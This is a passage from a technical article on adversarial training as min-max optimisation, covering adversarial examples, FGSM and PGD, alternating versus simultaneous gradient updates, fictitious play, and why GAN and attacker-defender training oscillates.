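# Adversarial training as min-max optimisation: how attacker and defender updates interact, why they oscillate, and how training is kept stable

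## The attacker, the classifier and the loss they share

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to give correct outputs on inputs altered to make it fail. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, from about 2014, and later applied it to other models, including language models. It combines two procedures: an attacker searches for alterations that raise the model's loss, a number that measures its error, and a defender adjusts the model to lower the loss on those altered inputs. In ordinary training, many small improvements add up, but here they may not, because the two procedures push the loss in opposite directions.

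### A small change that flips an answer

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label, such as "3" or "7". Its answers depend on parameters, written $\theta$, of which a neural network may have millions. Training also needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is small when the classifier confidently gives input $x$ its correct label $y$ and large when it does not. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a gradient step subtracts a small multiple of it:

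$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. An attacker can instead keep $\theta$ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input $x$, and move $x$ in the direction that increases the loss. The result is an adversarial example, which lecture notes from MIT define as an input that an attacker has crafted to make a model misbehave. In the standard case, it is an image that looks unchanged to a person.

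A linear classifier shows how this can happen. It computes a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the input's features, and outputs $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Suppose the input has 100 features, every weight is either $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and the score is 2, so the classifier correctly outputs $+1$. An attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change takes 0.025 off the score, so the hundred changes together lower it by 2.5, to $-0.5$, and the classifier now outputs $-1$. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x})$, rises from 0.13 to 0.97. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, and would typically move the score by only about 0.25.

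*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general rule for turning a score $s$ into its exact negative. Every feature moves by the same amount $t$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that each move pushes the score towards zero and past it:

$$t = \frac{2|s|}{\|w\|_1}$$

The denominator $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 50 in the example, so each feature has to move by 0.08. With 10,000 features of the same weight and the same score of 2, each would have to move by only 0.0008. High-dimensional inputs are fragile because the effects of many negligible changes add up in the score.

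Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The error of a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the loss. For neural networks they proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that replaces $x$ by $x + \epsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of test images under this attack. When they trained a network of the same kind on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM images, recomputing those images as the parameters changed, the error under attack fell to 17.9%. Networks trained with random pixel noise of the same maximum size still had 86% to 90% error under attack,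 so the gain came from training on the harmful directions and not from noise in general.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole arrangement as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on one example. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over examples $x$ with labels $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, or in practice over the training set. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for parameters that make this average as low as possible.

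For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every $\delta$ that changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Training with a budget of zero is ordinary training (University of Waterloo course slides). In the linear example, a budget of 0.05 is enough to flip the answer, but 0.03 is not. The budget must be small enough that the label stays correct, since an attacker with a large enough budget could redraw a 3 as a 7.

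For the linear classifier, the inner maximum also has a closed form. The worst perturbation lowers $y\,w^\top x$ by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so the worst-case logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\|w\|_1})$, and training becomes an ordinary minimisation over $w$. Neural networks have no such closed form, so the attacker has to search for a $\delta$ that gives a high loss. One method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and projects $\delta$ back into $\mathcal{S}$ after each one.

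Mądry and colleagues stress that a small value of the true objective guarantees that no allowed perturbation fools the network. But the attacker has to search for the inner maximum, and any particular attack finds only a lower bound on it. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the defender is robust, because the attacker may be poor.

### One round, in two orders

Write $\phi$ for whatever the attacker controls, and $L(\theta,\phi)$ for the average loss when a defender with parameters $\theta$ meets that attacker. With simultaneous updates, both sides compute their gradients at the old state and then move:

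```
g_def = gradient of L in θ, at (θ, φ)
g_att = gradient of L in φ, at (θ, φ)
θ = θ - α * g_def
φ = φ + β * g_att
```

With alternating updates, the defender moves first and the attacker computes its gradient against the result:

```
θ = θ - α * (gradient of L in θ, at (θ, φ))
φ = φ + β * (gradient of L in φ, at (θ, φ))   # θ is already new
```

The order of updates can determine whether the parameters stay bounded. For the loss $L = \theta\phi$, with both parameters starting at 1 and a step size of 0.1, one simultaneous round gives $(0.9, 1.1)$ and one alternating round gives $(0.9, 1.09)$. This small difference compounds over repeated rounds. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee, Cho and Yun, 2024) cites earlier work showing that, on this loss, simultaneous updates keep moving away from the solution at $(0,0)$, while alternating updates stay bounded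 but never reach it.

Practitioners mostly use alternating updates, but theorists have mostly analysed simultaneous ones, because an alternating round consists of two half-steps and is harder to analyse, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*. They analysed alternating updates for losses that curve upward in the defender's parameters and downward in the attacker's. Let $\kappa$ be the condition number, roughly the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Close to the solution, alternating updates need a number of rounds proportional to $\kappa$, while simultaneous updates can need a number proportional to $\kappa^2$. Lee and colleagues proved a smaller advantage that holds from any starting point. If all the condition numbers in their bounds equal $\kappa$, the bounds are proportional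 to $\kappa^{3/2}$ for alternating updates and $\kappa^2$ for simultaneous ones. Neural networks do not have this curvature, so although these results are a good reason to alternate, they don't guarantee that an alternating run will settle.

### Where the game could come to rest

A best response is the choice that is optimal for one side while the other is held fixed. A saddle point is a pair $(\theta^*, \phi^*)$ in which each choice is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by moving alone:

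$$L(\theta^*, \phi) \le L(\theta^*, \phi^*) \le L(\theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{for all } \theta, \phi$$

The attacker and the classifier play a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

Letting the two sides play best responses in turn can fail to find a saddle point. Yu (2021), in the lecture notes *Minimax*, shows this with the loss $\theta\phi$, where both numbers are confined to the interval from $-1$ to $1$. If $\phi = 1$, the defender's best response is $\theta = -1$. The attacker then does best with $\phi = -1$, the defender answers with $\theta = 1$, the attacker returns to $\phi = 1$, and the cycle repeats. The only saddle point is $(0,0)$, but the sequence never approaches it. When $\theta = 0$, every $\phi$ gives the same loss, so the attacker has no reason to choose $\phi = 0$ over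 any other value.

This is oscillation, in which the two sides keep changing in a repeating pattern without approaching a saddle point. In divergence, parameters or losses move further and further from a saddle point, as in the simultaneous updates above.

There may also be no saddle point. The maximum over $\phi$ of the minimum over $\theta$ never exceeds the minimum over $\theta$ of the maximum over $\phi$, and a saddle point requires the two to be equal. Suitable convexity conditions guarantee equality, but deep networks don't satisfy them. Without a saddle point, the min-max objective still makes sense as a game in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds with full knowledge of the classifier. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) argues for this reading because a classifier's parameters are often public.

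### Attackers with and without parameters

Per-example attackers such as FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each input from the classifier's current gradients, and the training loop discards it after use. A trained attacker is a model with parameters $\phi$ that carry over from one update to the next. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) describes an early example. Hamm and Mehra used a network with three layers of 300 units that takes an image and its label and produces the altered image in a single pass.

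Using a neural network as the attacker can make adversarial training faster. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One pass through the data took about 1,311 seconds with a ten-step gradient attack, 618 seconds with an attacker network that received the image and the classifier's gradient, and 805 seconds with a version that applied the network twice. The classifier from the two-step version was also more robust, keeping 54.3% accuracy against a 20-step gradient attack, compared with 47.0% for the conventionally trained one. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) likewise reports that a classifier trained against an attack network reached adversarial losses close to those of a PGD-trained classifier. The attacker network's input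 matters a great deal, though. When Jiang and colleagues gave it only the image, the resulting classifier scored 94.53% on clean images and 0.01% under the 20-step attack.

For the stability of training, the important difference between attackers is whether they keep parameters from one round to the next. Under the product loss, an attacker without parameters computes its best response in every round, $\phi = 1$ when $\theta$ is positive and $\phi = -1$ when $\theta$ is negative. A defender that starts at $\theta = 1$ with step size 0.1 then moves straight to zero and stays within one step of it. In effect, it is minimising $|\theta|$, an ordinary function of one variable. If the attacker instead keeps $\phi$ between rounds and updates it in small steps, the same loss produces the endless motion described earlier, because $\phi$ still reflects the defender's earlier positions.

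Training with a per-example attacker can still go wrong. Jiang and colleagues point out that a badly solved inner problem can give the defender a gradient that points the wrong way, and that a cycle may follow. A training loop that stores and reuses old perturbations also restores some of the memory that the attacker itself lacks.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it can vary widely with the attack. With the same parameters throughout, the two-step classifier of Jiang and colleagues scored 85.35% on clean images, 83.10% under 100,000 random perturbations per image, 54.32% under 20 gradient steps and 52.12% under 100 gradient steps.

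Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker causes the failure it seeks, such as a wrong label from a classifier or, possibly, a forbidden answer from a language model. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt, so that needs to be stated too. Under the 20-step attack above, 45.7% of all test images end up with a wrong label. If only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack count as attempts, and the attack corrects none of the others, the success rate is about 36%.

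If training is unstable, the final checkpoint may be robust only to the last attacker it was trained against. Hamm and Mehra tested an extreme case of this on MNIST. They attacked a classifier with FGSM, retrained it on a mix of clean and attacked images, and repeated both steps for 80 rounds. The table gives percentage error for a budget of 0.4, on pixel values from $-1$ to $1$.

| Classifier | Images from attack 1 | Images from attack 2 | Images from attack 80 | Fresh attack on this classifier |
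|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.5 | 80.6 | 12.2 | 98.5 |
| Retrained on attack 1 | 1.7 | 89.8 | 10.2 | 89.8 |
| Retrained on attack 2 | 68.1 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 68.6 |
| Retrained on attack 80 | 68.8 | 33.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The second retraining undid most of what the first had achieved. By round 80 the classifier withstood even a fresh FGSM attack, but images made 80 rounds earlier against the undefended network still fooled it more than two-thirds of the time, and a newly trained attacker network with the same budget fooled it every time. Testing only with fresh FGSM attacks would therefore have made the run look successful. The pattern varies with the budget. At 0.1, the round-80 classifier had only 2.8% error on the oldest images but was weaker against a fresh attack, with 11.7% error.

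The choice of checkpoint can matter just as much within a single run. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, lists results for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against FGSM. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its best checkpoint classified 42.6% of images correctly and its last checkpoint classified 1.5%. Both checkpoints classified 94% correctly under FGSM.

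## Why gradient steps on a shared loss go in circles, 1951 to 2018

### Answering the opponent's whole record

Alternating best responses cycle on the product loss because each side responds only to the other's latest choice. George W. Brown proposed a way around this in a RAND Corporation report of 1949 and a paper of 1951. In his procedure, fictitious play, each side treats the frequencies of the opponent's past choices as probabilities and makes the choice that does best against them. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the two sides update alternately and mentioned simultaneous updating only as a minor variant. Almost all later work uses the simultaneous form.

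In a small example of the simultaneous form, the defender and the attacker each choose $-1$ or $+1$, and the loss is the product of their choices. Both start with $+1$. In each later round, the defender takes the opposite sign to the sum of the attacker's past choices, and the attacker takes the same sign as the sum of the defender's. A player repeats its last choice if the opponent's sum is zero. After the first round, the defender plays $-1$ for 6 rounds, $+1$ for 14, $-1$ for 22, and so on, with each run eight rounds longer than the last. The choices never settle, but their averages approach the saddle point at $(0,0)$ at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds. The absolute values of the two averages add up to 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

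In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) proved a similar result for every finite zero-sum game, whether the updates are simultaneous or alternating. After $t$ rounds, the highest average loss that any single attacker choice would have caused against the defender's past choices is an upper bound on the loss at a saddle point. The lowest average loss that any single defender choice would have suffered against the attacker's past choices is a lower bound. Robinson used induction on the size of the game to show that the difference between these bounds, called the duality gap, tends to zero.

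Her proof divides the play into long blocks and tracks a running total, equal to the gap multiplied by $t$. If some choice is never a best response during a block, the two sides are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, so the block adds little to the total. If every choice is a best response at some moment in the block, none can have fallen far behind the others, and the total is at most four times the largest loss times the length of the block. In both cases the total grows more slowly than $t$, so the gap shrinks to zero.

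Convergence can be very slow, though. The classical bound for a game with $m$ choices on one side and $n$ on the other shrinks like $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten choices each, halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$, as in the example above. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a ten-by-ten game whose gap shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$. Then, for every whole number $k \ge 2$, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$. Their game for $k=4$ has 20 choices per player, and shrinking the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

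Even the averages need not converge to a single point. If a player has a range of equilibrium strategies, Robinson's theorem guarantees only that the average approaches that range. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some such games the average keeps moving for ever, however the players break ties. Robinson's theorem also applies only to zero-sum games, and Berger recalls that Lloyd Shapley found a three-by-three game outside that class in which the averages do not converge at all.

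The average in Robinson's theorem is a mixture of choices, which a player carries out by drawing one of its past choices at random. A defender training a neural network could do this by storing its old networks and picking one at random for each input. Averaging the parameters of those networks is a different operation, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters, and Robinson's theorem does not cover the result.

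### Gradient steps on both sides

Fictitious play also needs a finite list of choices and an exact best response in every round. Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa, all economists, developed methods for continuous choices in a book of 1958, *Studies in Linear and Non-Linear Programming*. They wanted to minimise a cost $h(w)$ while keeping some quantity $g(w)$ at or below zero. Attaching a price $z \ge 0$ to the constraint turns this into a search for a saddle point of

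$$L(w,z) = h(w) + z\,g(w)$$

One side adjusts $w$ to lower $L$, and the other adjusts $z$ to raise it, so $z$ increases as long as $w$ violates the constraint.

In the Arrow–Hurwicz method, both sides follow their own gradients at once. *The proximal augmented Lagrangian method for nonsmooth composite optimization* (2016) writes the method as a flow in continuous time, with a dot for the rate of change:

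$$\dot w = -\nabla_w L(w,z), \qquad \dot z = \nabla_z L(w,z)$$

Replacing the continuous gradient flow with finite steps gives the simultaneous updates of adversarial training. In Uzawa's method, by contrast, one side solves its problem exactly and the other takes a single gradient step against that solution. Yu notes that an exact solution is wasteful when the opponent is about to move anyway, which is the usual reason for replacing it with a gradient step.

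The convergence proofs all need some condition on the loss. Arrow and Hurwicz described their results as local in the title of their chapter, meaning that they concern starting points near the solution. For the version with finite steps, Yu credits the first proof to Gol'shtein in 1972. It requires stable saddle points, at which each side's only best responses to the other are themselves saddle-point choices. The product loss fails this condition, since every attacker choice is a best response to $\theta = 0$. For Uzawa's method, *A remark on Uzawa's algorithm* (2018) restates a classical theorem in which the minimising side solves exactly and the other side takes steps of size $\delta$. The minimising side converges if

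$$\delta < \frac{2\mu}{C^2}$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves upward for the minimising side, and $C$ how strongly the two sides affect each other. The product loss has no curvature, so $\mu = 0$ and no positive step qualifies.

These conditions matter because the Arrow–Hurwicz method fails on some losses that are convex for one side and concave for the other. *A convex combination based primal-dual algorithm with linesearch* (2024) describes the later rules of Korpelevich and Popov, which extrapolate before stepping, as responses to that failure.

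### The product game in full

The simplest failure is the product loss itself. Write it as $f(x,y)=xy$, where $x$ is now the defender's single parameter and $y$ the attacker's. The defender's gradient is $y$ and the attacker's is $x$. With infinitely small steps, the motion is $\dot x = -y$ and $\dot y = x$, and Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, gives the solution:

$$x(t) = x_0\cos t - y_0 \sin t, \qquad y(t) = x_0 \sin t + y_0 \cos t$$

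This path circles the saddle point at a constant distance, even though each side always moves in the direction that helps it.

Finite simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ make things worse. The new values are

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

and the squared distance from the saddle point becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
x'^2 + y'^2 &= x^2 - 2\eta xy + \eta^2 y^2 + y^2 + 2\eta xy + \eta^2 x^2 \\
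&= (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)
\end{aligned}$$

The cross terms cancel and the squared terms remain. Each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it always ends outside the circle. With $\eta = 0.1$, every round multiplies the radius by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. Starting from a radius of 1, the pair reaches a radius of 1.64 after 100 rounds and about 145 after 1,000. One lap takes about 63 rounds and adds 37% to the radius.

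A smaller step slows the spiral, but the pair still moves outward. With $\eta = 0.01$, the pair takes 10,000 rounds to complete as many laps as it did in 1,000 before, and the radius ends at 1.65 instead of 145. Since $1+\eta^2$ exceeds 1 for every step size, no schedule of shrinking steps brings the pair closer to the saddle point than it started. Clipping the gradients doesn't either, because it shortens the steps but leaves them tangential. Confining both parameters to the interval from $-1$ to $1$ prevents divergence, but Yu shows that the radius then never falls below the smaller of its starting value and 1.

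With alternating steps, the attacker uses the defender's new value:

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x'$$

Now the quantity $Q = x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ stays exactly constant. To see this, factor its new value and substitute the attacker's update, which says that $y' - \eta x' = y$:

$$Q' = x'^2 + y'(y' - \eta x') = x'^2 + y'y = x'^2 + \eta x'y + y^2$$

Then use the defender's update in the same way, as $x' + \eta y = x$:

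$$Q' = x'(x' + \eta y) + y^2 = x'x + y^2 = x^2 - \eta xy + y^2 = Q$$

For $\eta = 0.1$, the pair therefore stays on the curve $x^2 - 0.1xy + y^2 = Q$, which is a nearly circular ellipse. Starting from $(1,0)$, its radius stays between 0.976 and 1.026, so the pair neither converges nor diverges. At $\eta = 2$ the curve stops being an ellipse, and from there on alternating updates can diverge too.

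The order of updates also affects how a whole set of starting points moves. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) illustrates this with a cat-shaped set of starting points and a step size of 0.2. Alternating updates bend the cat but preserve its area, while simultaneous updates multiply the area by 1.04 each round, making it about 2.6 times as large after 24 rounds. Zhang and colleagues identify the alternating rule as a symplectic integrator, a numerical scheme physicists use to simulate frictionless motion without a steady drift in energy.

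The same behaviour occurs with more than two parameters. If $x$ and $y$ are vectors and the loss is $x^\top B y$ for some matrix $B$, a change of coordinates splits the game into separate two-parameter product games, each scaled by a singular value $\sigma$ of $B$. Simultaneous steps multiply the radius in each game by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\sigma^2}$, so the pair with the largest $\sigma$ diverges fastest. Alternating steps keep every pair in a bounded orbit as long as $\eta\sigma < 2$ for the largest $\sigma$.

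The averages still converge, as in fictitious play. Each alternating round changes $y$ by $\eta x'$, so the average of the defender's values over $T$ rounds is $(y_T - y_0)/(\eta T)$. Because $y$ stays bounded, this average shrinks like $1/T$. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) reports the same rate for rock-paper-scissors, where each player's strategy is a set of three probabilities. At first the orbit repeatedly hits the boundary of the allowed set, where a probability reaches zero, and loses energy there. It then settles into a cycle that no longer touches the boundary, and from that point the gap of the averages shrinks like $1/T$.

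### Generative adversarial networks

For machine learning, the problem became practical in 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a way to produce realistic images by training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. They share one objective:

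$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator is a classifier with two labels, real and generated, and the generator is an attacker trained to produce inputs that the classifier mislabels. GANs differ in purpose from adversarial training, since users normally keep the attacker and discard the classifier.

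Goodfellow and colleagues worked out where this game should end. Against a fixed generator that produces images with density $p_g$, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If the generator produces some kind of image twice as often as it occurs in the data, the optimal discriminator's output $D^*$ is $1/3$ for that kind of image. At the equilibrium, the generator matches the data and $D^*$ is $1/2$ everywhere. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) proves that training converges to this equilibrium if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and the generator can adjust its density directly, in small steps. The proof relies on the objective being convex in the density. The objective is not convex in the parameters of a neural network, so the proof does not cover actual GAN training.

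Their algorithm takes $k$ gradient steps on the discriminator and then one on the generator, in the hope of keeping the discriminator close to its optimum. They used $k=1$ in their experiments because it took the least computation. Later GANs used more steps, and *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) cites systems with $k=5$ and $k=2$. It adds that a small $k$ is justified only if a small change to the generator causes only a small change in the best discriminator. In late 2016 Goodfellow preferred simultaneous updates with one step for each network, because extra discriminator steps had not usually given him a clear improvement.

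In practice, many GANs did not settle. Goodfellow's tutorial describes networks that moved from producing one kind of sample to another without reaching an equilibrium, and reproduces an example by Luke Metz and colleagues. Their data formed several separate clusters in the plane. The generator produced only one cluster at a time and moved to another when the discriminator had learned to reject the current one.

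Concentrating on a few outputs in this way is mode collapse. Total collapse is rare, according to Goodfellow, but partial collapse is common, where the generator produces many images with the same colours or several views of the same dog. His proposed explanation is the order of the two optimisations. If the discriminator could adapt fully to each generator, the best generator would reproduce all the data. If the generator instead adapts fully to a fixed discriminator, its best response is to put every sample on the single point the discriminator rates most realistic. Gradient steps on both sides don't enforce either order, but in practice they often behave like the second.

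Another common failure occurs when the discriminator is winning. Suppose it computes a score $a$ and outputs $D = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The derivative of the generator's loss $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$. When the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.001 of being real, the derivative has size 0.001, so the generator learns almost nothing even though its images are still easy to detect. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise $\log D$ instead, whose derivative is $1-D$, or 0.999 in this case. With this change the two sides no longer share one loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum and theorems such as Robinson's no longer apply.

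Mode collapse and vanishing gradients can both disrupt GAN training, so it was hard to tell whether the circling seen in the product game was a separate cause of instability. Goodfellow wrote in the tutorial that there was no theoretical argument that GAN training should converge or that it should not.

### What the eigenvalues measure

One way to answer the question is to examine the updates very close to an equilibrium, where any smooth game is approximately linear. Let the defender have parameters $\theta$ and the attacker $\phi$, and collect both directions of movement in one vector, $v = (-\nabla_\theta L,\ \nabla_\phi L)$. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of $v$:

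$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -H_\theta & -M \\ M^\top & H_\phi \end{pmatrix}$$

In the diagonal blocks, $H_\theta$ and $H_\phi$ contain the curvature of the loss with respect to each side's own parameters. The off-diagonal blocks contain the mixed second derivatives, $M_{ij} = \partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i\,\partial\phi_j$. They describe how each side's gradient changes when the other side moves, and they have opposite signs because one side minimises the loss while the other maximises it.

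A small displacement from the equilibrium evolves according to the eigenvalues of $J$. Each eigenvalue $a + bi$ scales its component of the displacement by $e^{at}$ and rotates it at speed $b$, so the component decays if $a$ is negative and grows if $a$ is positive. Ordinary training minimises a single loss, so its Jacobian is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues. Such training can be slow or overshoot, but with small steps the displacement doesn't rotate.

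For the product game the diagonal blocks are zero and the eigenvalues are $\pm i$, which means rotation without decay. If the loss also curves the right way for each side, as in

$$L = xy + \tfrac{c}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{c}{2}y^2$$

the eigenvalues become $-c \pm i$, and the circle turns into an inward spiral.

With finite simultaneous steps, an eigenvalue of $J$ turns into a factor $1 + \eta(a+bi)$ per round. The displacement shrinks if the size of this factor is below 1:

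$$(1+\eta a)^2 + \eta^2 b^2 < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta < \frac{-2a}{a^2+b^2}$$

Suppose $a = -0.01$. Without rotation, the updates would converge for any step size below 200. With a rotation speed of $b=1$, the step size must be below about 0.02. Even at the best step size, halving the distance to the equilibrium takes about 14,000 rounds, so a game that converges in theory can look as if it is circling for ever.

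*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes two 2017 papers that applied this test to GANs. In one, the same three researchers measured eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis in practice. In the other, Nagarajan and Kolter proved that all the eigenvalues have negative real parts when the data and the generator's samples are spread smoothly over the whole input space, so training with small enough steps converges locally. Natural images are probably not spread like that, because they seem to occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values.

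### The Dirac-GAN

To find out what happens on such a thin surface, Mescheder and colleagues reduced it to a single point. In their Dirac-GAN, all the real data sit at 0 on a line and the generator places all its samples at one position $g$. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $d \cdot x$, with a higher score for points that it takes to be generated. Each side has exactly one parameter, and the shared objective is

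$$L(g,d) = f(d\,g) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The generator minimises the loss and the discriminator maximises it. The only equilibrium is $g = d = 0$, where the samples coincide with the data and the discriminator does not separate them. Near that point $f(dg)$ is approximately $f(0) + dg/2$, so the game behaves like the product game at half speed, with eigenvalues $\pm i/2$.

Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data and the discriminator starts with slope zero. While the generated samples lie to the right of the data, the discriminator keeps raising its slope, which pushes the generator left, towards the data. The slope is therefore steepest when the generator reaches the data, and it pushes the generator past. Only then does the discriminator begin to lower its slope, and the same sequence repeats on the other side.

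When $g = 0$, the discriminator's gradient is $f'(0)\,g = 0$, so its slope $d$ does not move towards zero even though the generated samples are perfect. With infinitely small steps, $g^2 + d^2$ stays constant at any distance from the equilibrium.

Finite steps behave as they do in the product game. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates increase the distance from the equilibrium in every round, for every step size and every starting point other than the equilibrium. Alternating updates circled in their experiments without any sign of convergence. For $n_g$ generator steps and $n_d$ discriminator steps of size $h$ per round, the relevant quantity is

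$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}h\sqrt{n_g n_d}$$

When $\alpha$ is at most 2, the update factors have size exactly 1, so extra discriminator steps add no damping near the equilibrium. With $h=0.1$, taking five discriminator steps per round instead of one only shortens a lap from about 126 rounds to 56.

The best discriminator also changes too abruptly for a fixed number of discriminator steps to reach it each round. In the Wasserstein GAN variant, $f(t)=t$ and the slope must stay between $-1$ and 1, so the best slope is 1 when the generator is to the right of the data and $-1$ when it is to the left. Even a tiny generator step flips the best slope if it crosses the data. Mescheder and colleagues proved that this variant does not generally converge with a fixed step size, although it would if the discriminator were trained to its optimum in every round.

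The Dirac-GAN is simple enough to rule out other explanations for the circling. It has no sampling noise, its networks are powerful enough for the task, and mode collapse is impossible because the data have only one mode. The shared loss and the update rule are therefore enough to cause circling. Whether circling is also the main fault in large GANs is less certain. When Mescheder and colleagues added a penalty on the discriminator's slope at the real data, the Dirac-GAN converged, and GANs on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet trained stably where unpenalised ones soon collapsed. But on simple two-dimensional data, the penalty gave only slightly better results than no penalty. The Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN but has worked well in practice, so a GAN can evidently produce good images without converging.

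The circling also occurs when the loss is not convex. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies games in which each side's parameters pass through a non-convex function, and the outputs of the two functions enter a bilinear loss. For some starting points, the parameters keep oscillating in continuous time, like an ideal pendulum. For others, they can stop at a point where one of the functions is flat, even if that point is not an equilibrium of the game.

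### Trained attackers and per-example attackers

A classifier and a trained attacker have the same structure as a GAN. Both have parameters, the classifier lowers a shared loss while the attacker raises it, and the Jacobian has off-diagonal blocks of opposite sign. The same results about rotation and step size therefore apply, and a few extra attacker steps per round are not guaranteed to damp the rotation. The attacker's gradient can also vanish, as the generator's does. If the attacker raises the usual loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size $1-p$. Against a classifier that is 99.9% confident, that is 0.001, the same as for the losing generator in a GAN.

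A classifier trained against an attacker has a different equilibrium from a GAN. In a GAN, real and generated images become identical, so the discriminator can't tell them apart, whereas a 3 with a small perturbation is still a 3, and a good classifier should still label it correctly with high confidence. The defender must also classify clean examples, which give its loss curvature that doesn't depend on the attacker. This curvature can make the real parts of the eigenvalues negative, much as the terms in $c$ did above. The perturbation budget bounds the attacker's outputs, though the parameters on both sides can still spiral outward without limit. These differences suggest that a classifier with a trained attacker should usually be easier to stabilise than a GAN, but they don't guarantee it. The budget can even make the attacker's best response jump, as in the Wasserstein case, because the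 worst perturbation often lies at the edge of the allowed set and can switch to another edge after a small change in the classifier.

With a per-example attacker, only $\theta$ persists from round to round, so the Jacobian has no attacker rows and no blocks of opposite sign. If the attacker finds the true maximum, this is Uzawa's method with the attacker's side solved exactly, and the defender descends a single function, the worst-case loss. Wherever that loss is smooth, the Jacobian of its gradient is symmetric, so the defender cannot orbit. The defender can still jitter at a kink, as ordinary descent does when minimising $|\theta|$, but smaller steps reduce the jitter.

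This argument depends on the attack finding the exact maximum. If the attack stops short, the defender's steps may not follow the gradient of any single function, so steady descent is no longer guaranteed.

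## Update rules that damp the circling, 1976 to 2026

In the product game, plain gradient steps circle or spiral outward at every step size. The remedies therefore change how each side uses its gradients, or add curvature to the loss. They matter mainly when both sides keep their parameters from round to round, as in a GAN or a classifier with a trained attacker.

### Reading the gradient one step ahead

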